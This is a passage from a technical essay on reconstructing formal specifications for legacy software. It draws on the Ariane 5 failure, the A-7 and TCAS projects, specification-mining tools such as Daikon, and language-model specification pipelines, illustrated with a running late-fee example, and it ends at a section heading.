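During those 40 seconds, the function converted a value called BH, which depends on horizontal velocity, from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold values up to 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an error in such a conversion. They protected four but left three, including BH, unprotected because the computer was supposed to use no more than 80% of its capacity. They had reasoned that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the three within range. This was true for BH on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster.

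The failure then took less than three seconds.

1. BH became too large, the conversion failed, and the backup unit shut down its processor.
2. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit, which had the same hardware and software, shut down for the same reason.
3. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data.
4. The main computer swiveled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
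5. The rocket turned sharply, and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

The supplier had followed the unit's specification, which required the processor to stop after any such error. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of that specification, so nothing required a test under the new flight conditions. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the problem. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the unit met its specification (S), but the assumptions about its environment (K) were false.

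A formal proof might have helped, but it would not have been enough by itself. An attempt to prove that the software never fails for any 64-bit value of BH would have failed at the conversion, and someone would have had to add a precondition such as "BH is at most 32,767". An engineer with years of Ariane 4 flight data could have added it in good faith. The proof would then have succeeded, but the rocket would still have been lost unless someone compared the precondition with the new trajectory.

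The case also shows how little of an engineer's reasoning the code preserves. A reader could see that four variables were protected and three were not, and guess that the choice was deliberate. But the source code didn't refer to the reason, and the board found that the volume of other documents had unintentionally obscured it from outside reviewers. A specification copied from the code would also have required the alignment to continue after lift-off, even though the reason for this had long since gone. The board recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the code and its justification documents, and giving those documents the same attention as the code.

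### What the Navy found in the A-7

In the late 1970s the US Naval Research Laboratory and the Naval Weapons Center set out to rebuild the flight program for the A-7 attack aircraft. The new program had to do the same things as the old one, but no requirements document existed, and the procurement specifications were sketchy and out of date. *Specifying Software Requirements for Complex Systems* (Heninger, 1980) explains how a small team recovered the requirements.

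The program had about 12,000 assembly-language instructions. It received 70 data items from sensors, switches and a keypad and sent 95 to displays and other devices. Its tasks included navigation and calculating when to release weapons. The program was in service and its maintainers were available, a combination many owners of legacy systems don't have. The work was still surprisingly difficult because none of the documents were entirely accurate, nobody could answer every question, and people sometimes contradicted each other. The team had to experiment with the existing system to answer some questions.

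The pilots' manuals covered all of the aircraft's electronics, so it was hard to tell whether the program or another device performed a function, or whether a sentence advised the pilot or described a restriction that the program enforced. The technical documents described the code's algorithms and flow without separating what the Navy required from what a programmer had happened to choose.

The team wrote its questions before looking for answers. It drew up the table of contents before examining the A-7, because otherwise the team would have drifted toward the questions that the available material made easy to answer. It then made a standard form for each data item. When someone thought to ask what value the computer reads while a pilot is turning a switch between positions, the team added the question to the form and had to answer it for every switch.

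Heninger and colleagues at first planned to describe each output as a mathematical function of the inputs. But this required intermediate values from the existing program, then further values to explain those, and they would have ended up describing the code. They described outputs in terms of the aircraft instead. For instance, one output had to change when the aircraft crossed 70° latitude, and they left the programmer to decide how to detect this. This approach is close to what Zave and Jackson recommended 17 years later, and it is a good defense against a misled specification, because a pilot can understand a rule about latitude and tell whether it is wrong.

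The team put the conditions for each output into tables. If a row contains the conditions c₁ to cₙ, then two things must be true:

c₁ or c₂ or … or cₙ always holds, and
cᵢ and cⱼ never hold together when i ≠ j.

If the late fee were specified in a table whose columns had no gaps or overlaps, the author would have to put day 30 in exactly one column. The author might choose the wrong column, but could not accidentally leave day 30 undecided, as they could by writing "customers pay after about a month."

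The team also checked the document with the engineers and programmers who maintained the system. It showed them a list of fundamental assumptions that it thought would always be true of the system, and they rejected all but four. One rejected assumption was that the computer would calculate weapon release for only one target at a time, which was true of the existing program but might change. Heninger credits the method's success to reviewers recognizing errors much more easily than omissions. Experts may therefore give a better answer when shown a wrong written statement than when asked an open question.

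The finished document had 500 pages and replaced several shelves of older material. Producing it took about 17 person-months, including the time spent inventing the techniques. That is roughly one person-month for every 700 instructions. At the same rate, a program with a million instructions would take nearly 120 person-years.

The tables also exposed errors in the program. The maintainers had once changed the distance at which a display turns on to 22 nautical miles but accidentally left it at 20 elsewhere in the code. Someone with only the code would have had no reason to prefer either value, but the maintainers knew which was newer. Heninger does not say how many errors remained in the document itself. The plan was to run the old program's acceptance tests on the new one, which would reveal some of them.

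### Review by experts and comparison with real runs

TCAS II warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues (1994, *Requirements specification for process-control systems*) wrote a formal specification of it by working back from an existing design. Engineers had written that design largely in pseudocode, an informal mixture of English and programming notation. Leveson and her colleagues wanted aviation experts with no training in computer science or mathematics to be able to review the specification, so they designed RSML, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the transitions between them.

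The specification is about 400 pages long, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted it as the official version, according to a University of Washington lecture slide, *TCAS specification*. Adoption gave the document an authority that the A-7 team's reconstruction could not have had on its own, because a rule the regulator has adopted is required even if it began as a researcher's reading of old pseudocode. But adoption does not remove mistakes. Heimdahl and Leveson later ran automated checks on parts of the specification and found situations where two conflicting rules applied and others where no rule did.

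Researchers used a more mechanical check for TCP/IP, the set of protocols that carries most internet traffic. Programs use TCP/IP through a set of calls named the Sockets API. The official descriptions were in prose, which a computer can't compare with a test run, so Bishop, Fairbairn and colleagues (2018), in *Engineering with Logic*, wrote a specification in the language of HOL, a proof assistant. The specification permits several outcomes in many places because timing varies and the standards leave some choices open.

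The researchers then recorded several thousand traces from the FreeBSD, Linux and Windows XP operating systems. A trace here is a record of the calls and network messages in one run. A checker built on top of HOL tried to establish, for each trace t, that

t ∈ Beh(S)

or in other words, that the specification allows what the system did. If it doesn't, either the specification is wrong or the system has a bug, and a person has to work out which. *Engineering with logic*, an earlier paper on the project, reports many differences between the three systems and a number of bugs.

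Comparing a specification with traces from real systems is a good way to catch one that forbids something those systems do, but a much worse way to catch one that permits too much. A specification that allowed every conceivable run would match every trace. Traces also can't reveal a bug that the researchers copied into the specification, because the system will keep behaving that way. A reviewer who knows the subject might notice both problems but would probably miss a timing error that occurs once in a thousand runs, so it makes sense to use reviewers as well as traces.

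The effort required is another obstacle. The TCP/IP project involved eight researchers and a specially written checker. Bishop and colleagues argue that similar methods could take relatively little effort if engineers used them while designing a system and controlled how much the specification leaves open, but it is too late to do that for a legacy system.

### What each source can and cannot establish

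These projects used different mixtures of documents, people and experiments, and none could rely on a single source. The following are the usual candidate sources for a business system.

| Source | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, contracts and company policy | Which rule someone with authority set, and from what date | Details that the text omits, such as rounding |
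| Manuals | What the company told its staff or customers | Whether the rule is still current, or whether the program enforces it |
| Tests | What result a developer expected for a particular input | What should happen for inputs that nobody tested |
| Change history | When a rule changed, who changed it and sometimes why | Whether the change was right |
| Bug reports and complaints | That someone objected to a behavior, and how the company replied | That behavior is right because nobody complained |
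| Users and former staff | Reasons, exceptions and workarounds that nobody wrote down | Exact figures and dates, which people misremember |
| Stored data | What the system did in real cases, and which cases occur | Whether those results were right |
| Code | What the program does now | Why it does so, or whether anyone wanted it |

A law or signed policy usually deserves the most weight, but only for the period in which it applied. A 2003 policy is strong evidence about 2003 but weaker evidence about the present if the company has changed its fees twice since.

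Sources can also agree because one of them copied another. A technical writer may have produced the manual by watching the program run. A developer may have created a test by running the program and saving its output as the expected result, in which case the test shows only that the behavior hasn't changed since. A clerk may know a rule only from the billing screen. Together, such sources amount to one piece of evidence, the code, so whoever collects the evidence should ask how each source got its information.

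A workable procedure borrows heavily from the A-7 project.

1. Before reading the code, write down the questions that a full specification must answer. For each output, ask what it should be in every situation, including after bad input.
2. List the available documents and people, and note which questions each can answer. The A-7 document had a chapter for this, called "Sources".
3. Copy each source's answer separately, with its date and exact wording, before trying to reconcile them. This also makes it possible to compare specifications drawn from separate sources later.
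4. Next to each rule, write what it assumes about the world and how someone could check the assumption.
5. Mark each rule as supported, in conflict or known only from the code. Keep the evidence on both sides of a conflict, and name a person with the authority to decide it.

The third step is tedious, and a team under pressure will want to write one tidy rule and move on. But the next reader won't be able to tell whether that rule came from a statute or from somebody's guess, and will trust it equally either way. The Ariane engineers had agreed on their reasoning about the unprotected variables, but reviewers could have challenged it more easily if the engineers had recorded it next to the code that depended on it.

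### The record for the late fee

Suppose a team follows this procedure at the billing company. The policy manual dates from 2003. The change history shows that in 2011 a programmer replaced "days < 30" with "days <= 30" and left the note "fix late fee start", with no reference to a request or memo. The team also finds a customer contract, a file of tests, a ledger going back to 2014 and a clerk who has answered billing calls since 2016.

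| Field | Entry for the starting day |
|---|---|
| Question | Does an ordinary customer who is exactly 30 days late pay a fee? |
| Evidence for a fee | The 2003 manual; the code until 2011 |
| Evidence against a fee | The present code; the 2011 change; the ledger, which has no fee for any account at exactly 30 days; the clerk, who tells callers that day 30 is free |
| Origin of the evidence | The ledger records what the code did, and the clerk learned the rule from the billing screen |
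| Sources with no answer | The contract, which refers to "company policy"; the tests, which use 10, 45 and 90 days; the complaints file |
| Assumption | The program that supplies "days" counts the due date as day 0 (checked) |
| Effect | Up to 25.00 per account on that one day |
| Status | In conflict |
| Who can decide | The head of billing |

The ledger and the clerk's account support the code only because they reflect what it does. The 2011 change is the only independent reason to think that somebody wanted day 30 to be free. The note suggests that the programmer acted deliberately, but it doesn't show whether the company had granted an extra day or the programmer had misread the policy. If the programmer has left, the head of billing may have to choose a rule for the future without learning what happened.

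The assumption about counting is worth checking before anyone spends time on the conflict. If the other program counted the due date as day 1, an account 30 days late would arrive with the value 31, the code would charge it, and the manual and the code would agree. Here the program counts the due date as day 0, so the manual and the code do disagree.

The record for the remaining rules is shorter.

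| Rule | Evidence | Gap or conflict | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fee is 1.5% of the balance | Manual, code, tests | None found | Supported |
| The company drops fractions of a cent | Manual, code | The tests use balances that give whole cents | Supported |
| The fee never exceeds 25.00 | Manual, code, a reply to a complaint in 2015 | None found | Supported |
| Type G customers pay no fee | Manual, code | No document defines type G, and the ledger lists a garden center under it | Rule supported, assumption in doubt |
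| The balance is never negative | None | The ledger contains negative balances, for customers who have overpaid | Unsupported assumption |

A proof would be most likely to hide the case in the last row. The specification copied from the code had a seemingly harmless precondition that the balance is at least 0, so the proof doesn't cover negative balances. If the routine receives a balance of −1,000.00 and any number of days above 30, it returns a fee of −15.00 for an ordinary customer, which means the company would pay the customer for being late. The monthly job may already skip customers who have overpaid, or set their days to 0. Until the team has looked at that job's code, the precondition belongs in the record as an unchecked assumption.

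## Mining rules from runs and source code

When a team has used up its documents and witnesses, it can still use specification mining, which automatically infers likely rules from a program's runs or source code. Researchers developed the main methods around 2000, long before language models could read code. A mining tool can propose rules for many of the gaps in a record like the billing company's without further interviews, and the rules are precise enough for a verifier to use. But mined rules are no better evidence of intent than the code itself.

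### Rules about values

Daikon, one of the most prominent miners, looks for conditions on a program's variables. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) explains how it works.

1. Daikon adds instructions to the program that record the values of its variables whenever a routine starts or returns.
2. Someone runs the program, usually on its tests.
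3. Daikon takes a list of 75 kinds of condition, such as "x is constant", "x ≤ y" and "y = ax + b", and fills them in with the recorded variables. At first it treats all of them as true.
4. It goes through the recorded values and discards every condition that any run violates.
5. It removes conditions that follow from others, and conditions that could easily be coincidences.

The conditions that survive at the start of a routine are candidate preconditions, and those that survive at its return are candidate postconditions.

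To spot coincidences, Daikon calculates how likely a pattern would be in random data. Suppose a variable x takes one of ten values, including 0, each equally likely. The probability that x is never 0 in three runs is 0.9³, or about 0.73, so three runs are little evidence for the rule "x is never 0". For 100 runs the probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and Daikon would report the rule unless the user had set an extremely strict threshold.

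*Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) reports the first experiments with Daikon. On small textbook programs, Daikon rediscovered the invariants that the textbook's author had written for them. It also found invariants in a C program that had none written down, and these helped with changing the program.

Daikon's results depend heavily on the runs. Ernst and colleagues demonstrate it on a small Java program for a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first one removed. Daikon reported, among other conditions, that the stack's capacity is never negative and that no item on it is null, meaning empty. The output presents both conditions the same way, but only the first is a requirement of the program, which fails if the capacity is negative. Daikon reported the second only because the tests never tried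 a null item.

The same thing could happen with the late fee. The company's tests use balances for which the fee comes to whole cents, so from the tests alone Daikon could infer that the fee is exactly 1.5% of the balance whenever it is charged and below the cap. One run in which the routine drops a fraction of a cent would refute this. Ernst and colleagues point out that such mistakes help improve tests. A condition like "x > 0" may mean that nobody has tried zero or a negative number, and it shows which inputs to add.

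A verifier can check whether a mined condition holds for every input. When Ernst and colleagues passed Daikon's conditions for some Java programs to a verifier, it proved over 95% of them. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker results for whole specifications. With Daikon, a verifier accepted a Java method's whole specification for 34 of 120 methods in one collection and 159 of 662 in another.

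These results differ less than they seem to, because one false condition makes the whole specification wrong. If a method has 20 mined conditions and each is true with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all 20 are true with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

Houdini, another early tool, avoids this problem. It also fills in templates, but it removes the candidates that a verifier refutes instead of those that a run violates. Misu and colleagues found that its specifications passed for 113 of the 120 methods and 443 of the 662. However, 16.7% of the specifications that passed had no postcondition, so they required nothing of the result. Houdini's specifications also describe the code as it is, including any bugs.

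### Rules about the order of calls

Many rules govern the order in which a program does things. For example, it has to open a network connection before reading from it and should close it afterward. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) introduced a way to learn such rules from traces.

1. A tracer records each call that the program makes to a library, with its arguments and result.
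2. The miner links calls that use the same object. If one call returns connection number 7 and a later call reads from number 7, the two belong together.
3. It cuts the trace into short scenarios of linked calls and replaces the particular numbers with names such as x and y, so that scenarios about different connections look alike.
4. It learns a state machine that could have produced the scenarios. This is a diagram in which each arrow is a call and leads from one state to the next, with a record of how often the scenarios use each arrow.
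5. It removes the arrows that a run is unlikely to take. The paths that remain are the permitted orders of calls.

The last step relies on the observation that "common behavior is often correct behavior". Ammons and colleagues needed such a principle because a finite set of correct examples never determines a single rule. The examples always fit both a narrow rule that permits only them and broader rules that also permit sequences nobody has seen yet.

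A miner that relies on frequency can also learn a rule from a program that sometimes breaks it. In one of their examples, a server closes its connection at the end of every run except when it takes one rare path. Most traces don't include that path, so the mined rule requires the server to close the connection, and a verifier that examines every path could then find the bug.

Ammons and colleagues tested the miner on a rule from X11, a system for displaying windows on Unix computers. Programs that use X11's copy-and-paste mechanism must pass along a timestamp from the event, such as a mouse click, that triggered the request. When they trained the miner on traces from all their programs, it failed to discover the rule because several programs broke it. They then added traces one program at a time, and an expert inspected each trace that didn't fit the specification so far. This produced a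 compact state machine that closely matched the rule. Five of the 16 programs broke the rule. Two had bugs, and the other three harmlessly used the mechanism for a different purpose.

The expert had a great advantage because the X11 manual already stated the rule in English. For a legacy system with no manual, an expert would have much less basis for deciding whether an unusual trace was a bug or a legitimate exception.

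### Common patterns in source code

A miner can also analyze source code without running it, so it can examine paths that no test reaches. Engler, Chen and colleagues did this for Linux and OpenBSD in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001). They started with templates such as "a call to A must be followed by a call to B". Their tool filled in plausible pairs of functions and counted how often the code followed each rule.

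If 999 of 1,000 paths that lock some data later unlock it, the rule is probably real and the remaining path is probably a bug. If only one path contains both calls, the pairing may be an accident. Engler and colleagues ranked the candidates with a standard statistic:

z = (e/n − 0.9) / √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

In this formula, n is the number of cases and e is the number that follow the rule. If 999 of 1,000 cases follow it, z is about 10.4. If 19 of 20 do, z is about 0.7, because a few examples are weaker evidence even when nearly all of them agree. The researchers inspected the suspected bugs from the top of the list down and stopped when false alarms became too frequent. They found 195 bugs and 37 false alarms for the rule that a program must check whether certain functions have failed.

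Engler and colleagues also looked for places where the code implies two contradictory beliefs, a method that doesn't depend on frequency. For instance, a programmer may check whether a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) is null, and then use the address on the path where it is null. One of the two beliefs must be wrong, even if the tool can't determine which. Three checks of this kind for null pointers found 205 bugs in Linux, with 40 false alarms.

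Contradictions are especially useful in legacy systems because they can reveal a doubtful rule when no document survives. The A-7 program, for example, had two values for one display distance. If the billing company has a second program that prints reminder letters with a fee starting on day 30, comparing it with the late-fee routine would expose the conflict even if the manual had been lost.

### When normal behavior is wrong

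Except for the search for contradictions, these methods assume that what normally happens is what people wanted. That is a reasonable starting point for a program in daily use, since users would probably have complained about the most obvious errors. But the assumption can be wrong even when the miner has many observations.

Suppose one call to the late-fee routine in 50,000 has a negative balance, because the customer has overpaid. The team records 10,000 calls at random. The probability that none of them has a negative balance is

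(1 − 1/50,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82.

So there is at least an 82% chance that the recorded calls include no negative fee and Daikon reports "the fee is never negative" as a postcondition. But the code returns −3.00 for an ordinary customer who has a balance of −200.00 and is 45 days late. The team would need about 150,000 calls for a 95% chance of recording even one negative balance, and that account might not be late enough to produce a fee.

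Daikon's check for coincidences doesn't help here. If fees were random numbers, as likely to be negative as not, 10,000 in a row without a negative one would be practically impossible, so the rule looks extremely well supported. The check guards against having too few observations, but it can't detect that they leave out a certain kind of customer. Recording more calls may not help either. If the company handles overpayments in January, a team that records only in June could collect millions of calls without seeing an overpayment.

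The code violates the mined rule, but the rule is probably what the company wants, so trying to prove it could be very useful. The proof would fail, and the verifier might return the −200.00 account as a counterexample. But from the same 10,000 calls, Daikon would also report the precondition that the balance is never negative. That precondition excludes the account from the proof, just as it did in the specification copied from the code.

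Daikon discards any condition that even one run violates, so a single faulty run can remove a correct rule. If the recorded calls do include a negative fee, Daikon discards "the fee is never negative" and the specification permits negative fees.

For day 30, more data makes no difference. The code always charges 0.00, so every account exactly 30 days late supports the rule that day 30 is free. Daikon examines each return statement separately, and it could report that the number of days is at most 30 whenever the routine returns from its second line. If the manual is right, this rule is part of a misled specification, even though thousands of observations may support it.

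Counting patterns in source code has a similar problem. Programmers copy code, and the copies count as one piece of evidence, like the ledger and the clerk. Engler and colleagues found one locking error pasted into five device drivers and another error copied to seven places. In a commercial system, four callers checked whether a function had failed, although it no longer could. An early version could fail, and later programmers had imitated the old checks.

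Rare behavior can also be correct. A year-end job may call routines in an order the system uses on no other day, and a miner that removes uncommon sequences would drop that order. The three X11 programs that used copy-and-paste for their own purposes looked deviant, but their behavior was legitimate.

### False alarms in 200 projects

In *How Good are the Specs?*, Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues (2016) measured how well existing rules distinguish bugs from correct code. They collected 182 rules that people had written from the documentation of Java's standard library and 17 that a mining tool had inferred from traces. One hand-written rule requires a program to lock certain shared collections before going through their items.

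The researchers ran over 18,000 hand-written tests and 2.1 million generated ones on 200 open-source projects while a tool reported every violation of a rule. *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, a longer account of the study by Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues, explains that at least two reviewers inspected most of the violations. The researchers then sent the developers proposed fixes for those they judged to be bugs. Inspecting the violations and preparing the fixes took more than 1,200 hours.

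| | Hand-written rules | Mined rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules monitored | 182 | 17 |
| Violations inspected | 652 | 200, chosen at random |
| False alarms | 82.81% | 97.89% |
| Rules that led to at least one bug | 11 | 3 |

By the time of the longer account, developers had accepted or fixed 76 of the 95 bugs that the researchers reported and rejected only 3. But only about 1 in 6 violations of the hand-written rules pointed to a bug, and about 1 in 47 violations of the mined rules did. In most of the other cases, the rule was wrong or too strict, or the code was untidy but harmless.

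The result for mined rules comes from a small sample of 17 rules, all from one collection of 223. The researchers left out the other 206 because of problems with them. The result for hand-written rules is firmer. When the researchers repeated the experiment on 18 larger and more actively maintained projects, 85.95% of 742 violations were false alarms. They left mined rules out of the repeat because those rules had found so few additional bugs.

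Earlier papers on mining had reported false-alarm rates from 0% to 73.9%. Most had tested their rules on a handful of programs, often taken from other researchers' speed benchmarks, and few had asked developers whether the supposed bugs were real. Engler and colleagues also had far fewer false alarms, but they looked for different rules and read only the most promising reports, whereas Legunsen and colleagues sampled the mined violations at random. A team that mines its own system would be wise to rank the results and expect their quality to fall quickly down the list.

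When a rule is too strict, its proof fails on correct code and somebody has to investigate. This takes time but doesn't by itself create false assurance. However, if overly strict rules cause 46 of 47 failures, people may get used to weakening rules until the proofs succeed, and do the same when a real bug causes the next failure.

### Mining with a language model

Daikon can find only the kinds of condition on its list. A language model can propose others, and some recent work combines language models with the older methods. In *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?*, Liu, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the tests for a Java method and a record of values before and after each call. They withheld the method's code because many companies don't want to send their code to an outside model.

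The model wrote a specification, and a bounded model checker running on a local computer compared it with the code. The checker examined every possible run up to a limit of five repetitions of a loop. If the code did something the specification excluded, Liu and colleagues gave the model that case as a further observation and let it try again, up to three times in all. A second check made sure the specification allowed everything in the recorded runs.

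The method produced specifications that passed both checks for 11 of 22 tasks, 7 of them on the first attempt. In 9 of the other tasks, the model used notation that the checker didn't support, so those failures are weak evidence about whether the specifications were right. In the remaining 2, the model ran out of attempts.

This improves on mining from traces alone because the checker can find cases that the recorded runs missed. The late-fee routine has no loops, so the checker could find the account with a balance of −200.00 however rare such accounts are. But Liu and colleagues treat the existing program as correct. Given the counterexample, the model would drop the rule that fees are never negative or add a precondition that excludes the account. Either change would make the specification agree with the code without prompting anyone to ask what the company wants.

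Liu and colleagues instruct the model to list unsupported assumptions separately, as hypotheses, instead of writing them into the specification. Other miners could take the same precaution.

Models can also use evidence that traces don't contain. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, reports that postconditions that language models wrote from plain-English descriptions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection from large Java projects, including some that Daikon had missed. A description can record the intended behavior even when the program, and therefore its traces, are faulty. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) presents a model trained partly on mutants, which are copies of a program with a small deliberate change that makes them behave differently. The mutants provide examples of wrong behavior that aren't available to a miner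 using only traces of the program in service.

The older tools are still competitive at producing rules that a verifier will accept. In the comparison by Misu and colleagues, the best language-model setup passed for 68.3% of the methods in the smaller collection and 37.6% in the larger one, compared with 94.2% and 66.9% for Houdini. But the language models tested were behind the best ones available by late 2026, and the comparison favors simple rules that specify little, since these are easy to prove.

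### Using and labeling mined rules

Mining is safest when a wrong rule can't do harm. For example, if a verifier needs an invariant to prove something about a loop, a mined one either helps the proof or fails the verifier's check, so nobody has to know what the company intended. Ernst and colleagues report that tools using Daikon generated about 90% of the intermediate statements and proof steps for three distributed algorithms, which coordinate several computers.

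Mining rules is also a good choice when the owner has decided to keep the present behavior. A team moving a program to a new language can mine rules from the old version and check whether the new version breaks any. Mined rules are also useful in interviews, like the list of assumptions the A-7 team showed its reviewers. A clerk who couldn't list the rules for late fees might immediately object to "the fee is never negative" or "day 30 is free".

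A mined postcondition needs further evidence before it enters a specification as a requirement. Ernst and colleagues call Daikon's results "likely invariants", and Liu and colleagues call theirs "validated candidates". Both names rightly imply that the rules are tentative, but a reader also needs to know which runs a rule came from, whether it is true of the code and whether anyone wanted it. Suppose the billing team mines four rules, three from 10,000 recorded calls and one from the tests.

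| Mined rule | Observations | True of the code? | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fee is never negative | 10,000 calls, none with a negative balance | No: −200.00 at 45 days gives −3.00 | None yet |
| The fee never exceeds 25.00 | 10,000 calls, 600 of them at the cap | Yes | The manual and a reply to a complaint |
| There is no fee on day 30 | 130 calls at exactly 30 days | Yes | In conflict with the manual |
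| Below the cap, any fee charged is exactly 1.5% of the balance | Tests only, all with whole cents | No: 101.99 gives 1.52 | In conflict with the manual |

The second column should describe the relevant cases as well as the total, because 10,000 calls without a negative balance provide no information about customers who have overpaid. A verifier can fill in the third column. The fourth requires independent evidence. Until the team finds some, the record should list the rule as "known only from the code".

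## Having a language model write the specification

A language model can read the billing company's manual and code and write the rule for day 30 in a verifier's notation. Daikon and Houdini can't do this, because they work only from the program. Researchers have built many pipelines around language models since 2024, and most follow roughly the same steps.

1. Someone selects the code to specify and any documents that describe it.
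2. A tool splits the program into parts, usually single routines and loops.
3. The model proposes preconditions, postconditions and invariants for each part.
4. A parser and a type checker reject conditions that aren't valid in the specification language.
5. The verifier tries to prove that the code meets the remaining conditions.
6. If the proof fails, the pipeline returns the error to the model, which revises the specification. This repeats until the proof succeeds or the attempts run out.

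The procedure suits a program that its owner already trusts. On a legacy system, the sixth step can turn a correct specification into a wrong one, and choices in the earlier steps affect how easily that happens.

### Code, documents or both

A model given only the code can do little more than describe what the code does, although it may guess a routine's purpose from names and comments. If it is given only documents instead, it can't copy a bug from the code, but it has to fill any gaps in the documents with guesses.

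Text alone can be enough to produce a correct specification when the text is complete. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a system that wrote specifications from descriptions of programming problems. Of these specifications, 150 were logically equivalent to a reference specification, and only 7 (3.7%) were wrong after a language model had judged them. Random tests then caught 2 of the 7. A programming problem contains everything a solution needs, but the company's 2003 manual doesn't mention customers who have overpaid.

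Giving the model both an English description and the code provides the most information, but bugs in the code can make the specification wrong. In *OSVBENCH*, Li, Jiang and colleagues set 245 tasks based on Hyperkernel, an operating system kernel with a formal specification written by its developers. Each task included a correct English description of one system call (a program's request to the operating system) and the code that carries it out. In 196 of the tasks, they planted between one and five bugs in the code. A verifier then checked several versions of the kernel, some of them faulty, against the model's specification. The specification counted as correct only if the same versions passed and failed as with the developers' specification.

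The best of 12 models, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro, succeeded on 55.10% of all tasks and 63.27% of those with bug-free code. Models scored lower on buggy code than on bug-free code in 53 of 60 comparisons (12 models and five kinds of bug). The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Still, these models often failed to ignore the bugs, even though the English description was correct every time.

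### Splitting the program

Most systems are too long and complicated for a model to specify in one attempt. *Enchanting Program Specification Synthesis by Large Language Models* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presented an early solution called AutoSpec. It maps which routines call which, treats each loop as a separate part, and works from the bottom up. For a program that sorts a list, the model first writes conditions for the routine that swaps two items, then for the inner loop, the outer loop and the whole sorting routine. In each round, a prover removes the conditions that the code doesn't meet, so the model doesn't build on its own mistakes.

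AutoSpec verified 199 of 251 C programs, compared with 125 for earlier tools. Someone had already supplied the property to prove for each program, such as "the list is in ascending order", and AutoSpec only had to find the conditions needed to prove that the code satisfies it. If a bug in the program violates the property, AutoSpec can't find enough conditions and stops after five rounds.

Working from the bottom up can spread an unintended rule in old code from one routine to the specifications of the routines that call it. Once a routine has conditions, proofs about its callers use those conditions in place of its code. If the model derives "day 30 is free" from the late-fee routine, the specification of the monthly job inherits the rule, and a reviewer of that job may take it as settled.

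*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a system, BMC-Agent, that also bases a routine's conditions on how its callers use it. The system then checks whether the counterexamples that a bounded model checker finds are genuine. This could help with the negative balances, because the pipeline would have to examine whether the monthly job ever passes one to the routine.

### From a description to a formula

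NL2Postcond, one of the first tools to turn plain English into postconditions, prompted a model to write the whole condition at once. One prompt requested a detailed postcondition and another a simple one. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) reports that the detailed prompt often produced too many constraints, some of them in conflict, while the simple prompt often produced weak specifications. For a problem about whether two squares overlap, both prompts produced a condition requiring only that the answer be "YES" or "NO".

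Lee and Heo's system, also called Expecto, works from the top down. The model writes a formal outline and describes the missing parts in English, then defines those parts one at a time. For the late fee, the outline might be:

if Exempt(type) or InGrace(days), then fee = 0.00; otherwise fee = Charge(balance).

After each definition, a solver checks whether the unfinished specification can still agree with the available examples. Suppose the manual includes an example in which an ordinary customer owes 1,000.00, is 30 days late and pays a late fee of 15.00. If the model defines InGrace(days) as "days ≤ 30", the outline requires a fee of 0.00 for this customer. No definition of Exempt or Charge can change that, so the solver rejects the draft immediately and the model tries again. If the example came from the company's ledger, the solver would instead reject the manual's rule.

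Lee and Heo tested Expecto with a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, on 164 basic programming problems and 127 harder ones. A specification succeeded if it accepted every correct output in the test set and rejected more than half of the wrong ones. Expecto succeeded on 103 of the basic problems and 59 of the harder ones, compared with 86 and 24 for NL2Postcond's detailed prompt. In a separate comparison, writing specifications from the top down instead of all at once cut the number that failed both criteria from 143 to 8. The full system also explores several drafts in parallel, which takes 19 to 27 calls to the model per problem instead of about 3.

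The test of whether a specification rejects wrong outputs was lenient. The wrong outputs were correct ones shuffled among different inputs, so most were probably far from right. A specification with a one-day error could easily have passed.

Lee and Heo also tried 501 methods from Java projects with known bugs. This time the model saw each method's source code as well as the comment describing it.

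| Result for the specification | Methods |
|---|---|
| Accepts all the passing tests and catches the bug | 42 |
| Accepts all the passing tests but misses the bug | 401 |
| Catches the bug but rejects a passing test | 24 |
| Fails on both counts | 34 |

The 501 methods share only 336 bugs, so some of them may not have been faulty. Even so, about 80% of the specifications agreed with the program's normal behavior but also allowed the bug. Expecto did better than NL2Postcond, which fully succeeded 6 times with one prompt and 14 times with the other.

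In one of the 42 successes, a comment in the code helped the model write a specification that exposed an overflow error. The comment was on a routine that counts combinations, and it gave 66 as the largest input for which every result fits in the available space. The model included this limit and the exact formula in the specification. For the same routine, NL2Postcond's simple prompt produced a condition that the result be at least 1.

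### English first, or formal notation at once

A pipeline can also have the model list the rules in English, to be formalized later. Going straight to formal notation avoids a second translation, in which a rule may lose a detail, but models make many mistakes in languages they have rarely seen.

*Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) tested how well models write specifications for the 700 Java programs in FormalBench. When models received no examples, about 25% of their answers were invalid, often because they wrote ordinary comments instead of specifications. Two worked examples cut the invalid share to 5%, and guided reasoning steps cut it to 1%. On OSVBench, models that received no examples failed every task. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) reports that models still struggled to write specifications that compiled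 and were sufficient for a proof, though few of the specifications were logically inconsistent.

A parser catches invalid notation, so these errors waste time but rarely mislead anyone. An English list is useful for a legacy system because the head of billing can read "no fee up to and including day 30" and object to it. It therefore makes sense to start with the English rules and keep each one next to its formula.

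### Why repair can make a specification worse

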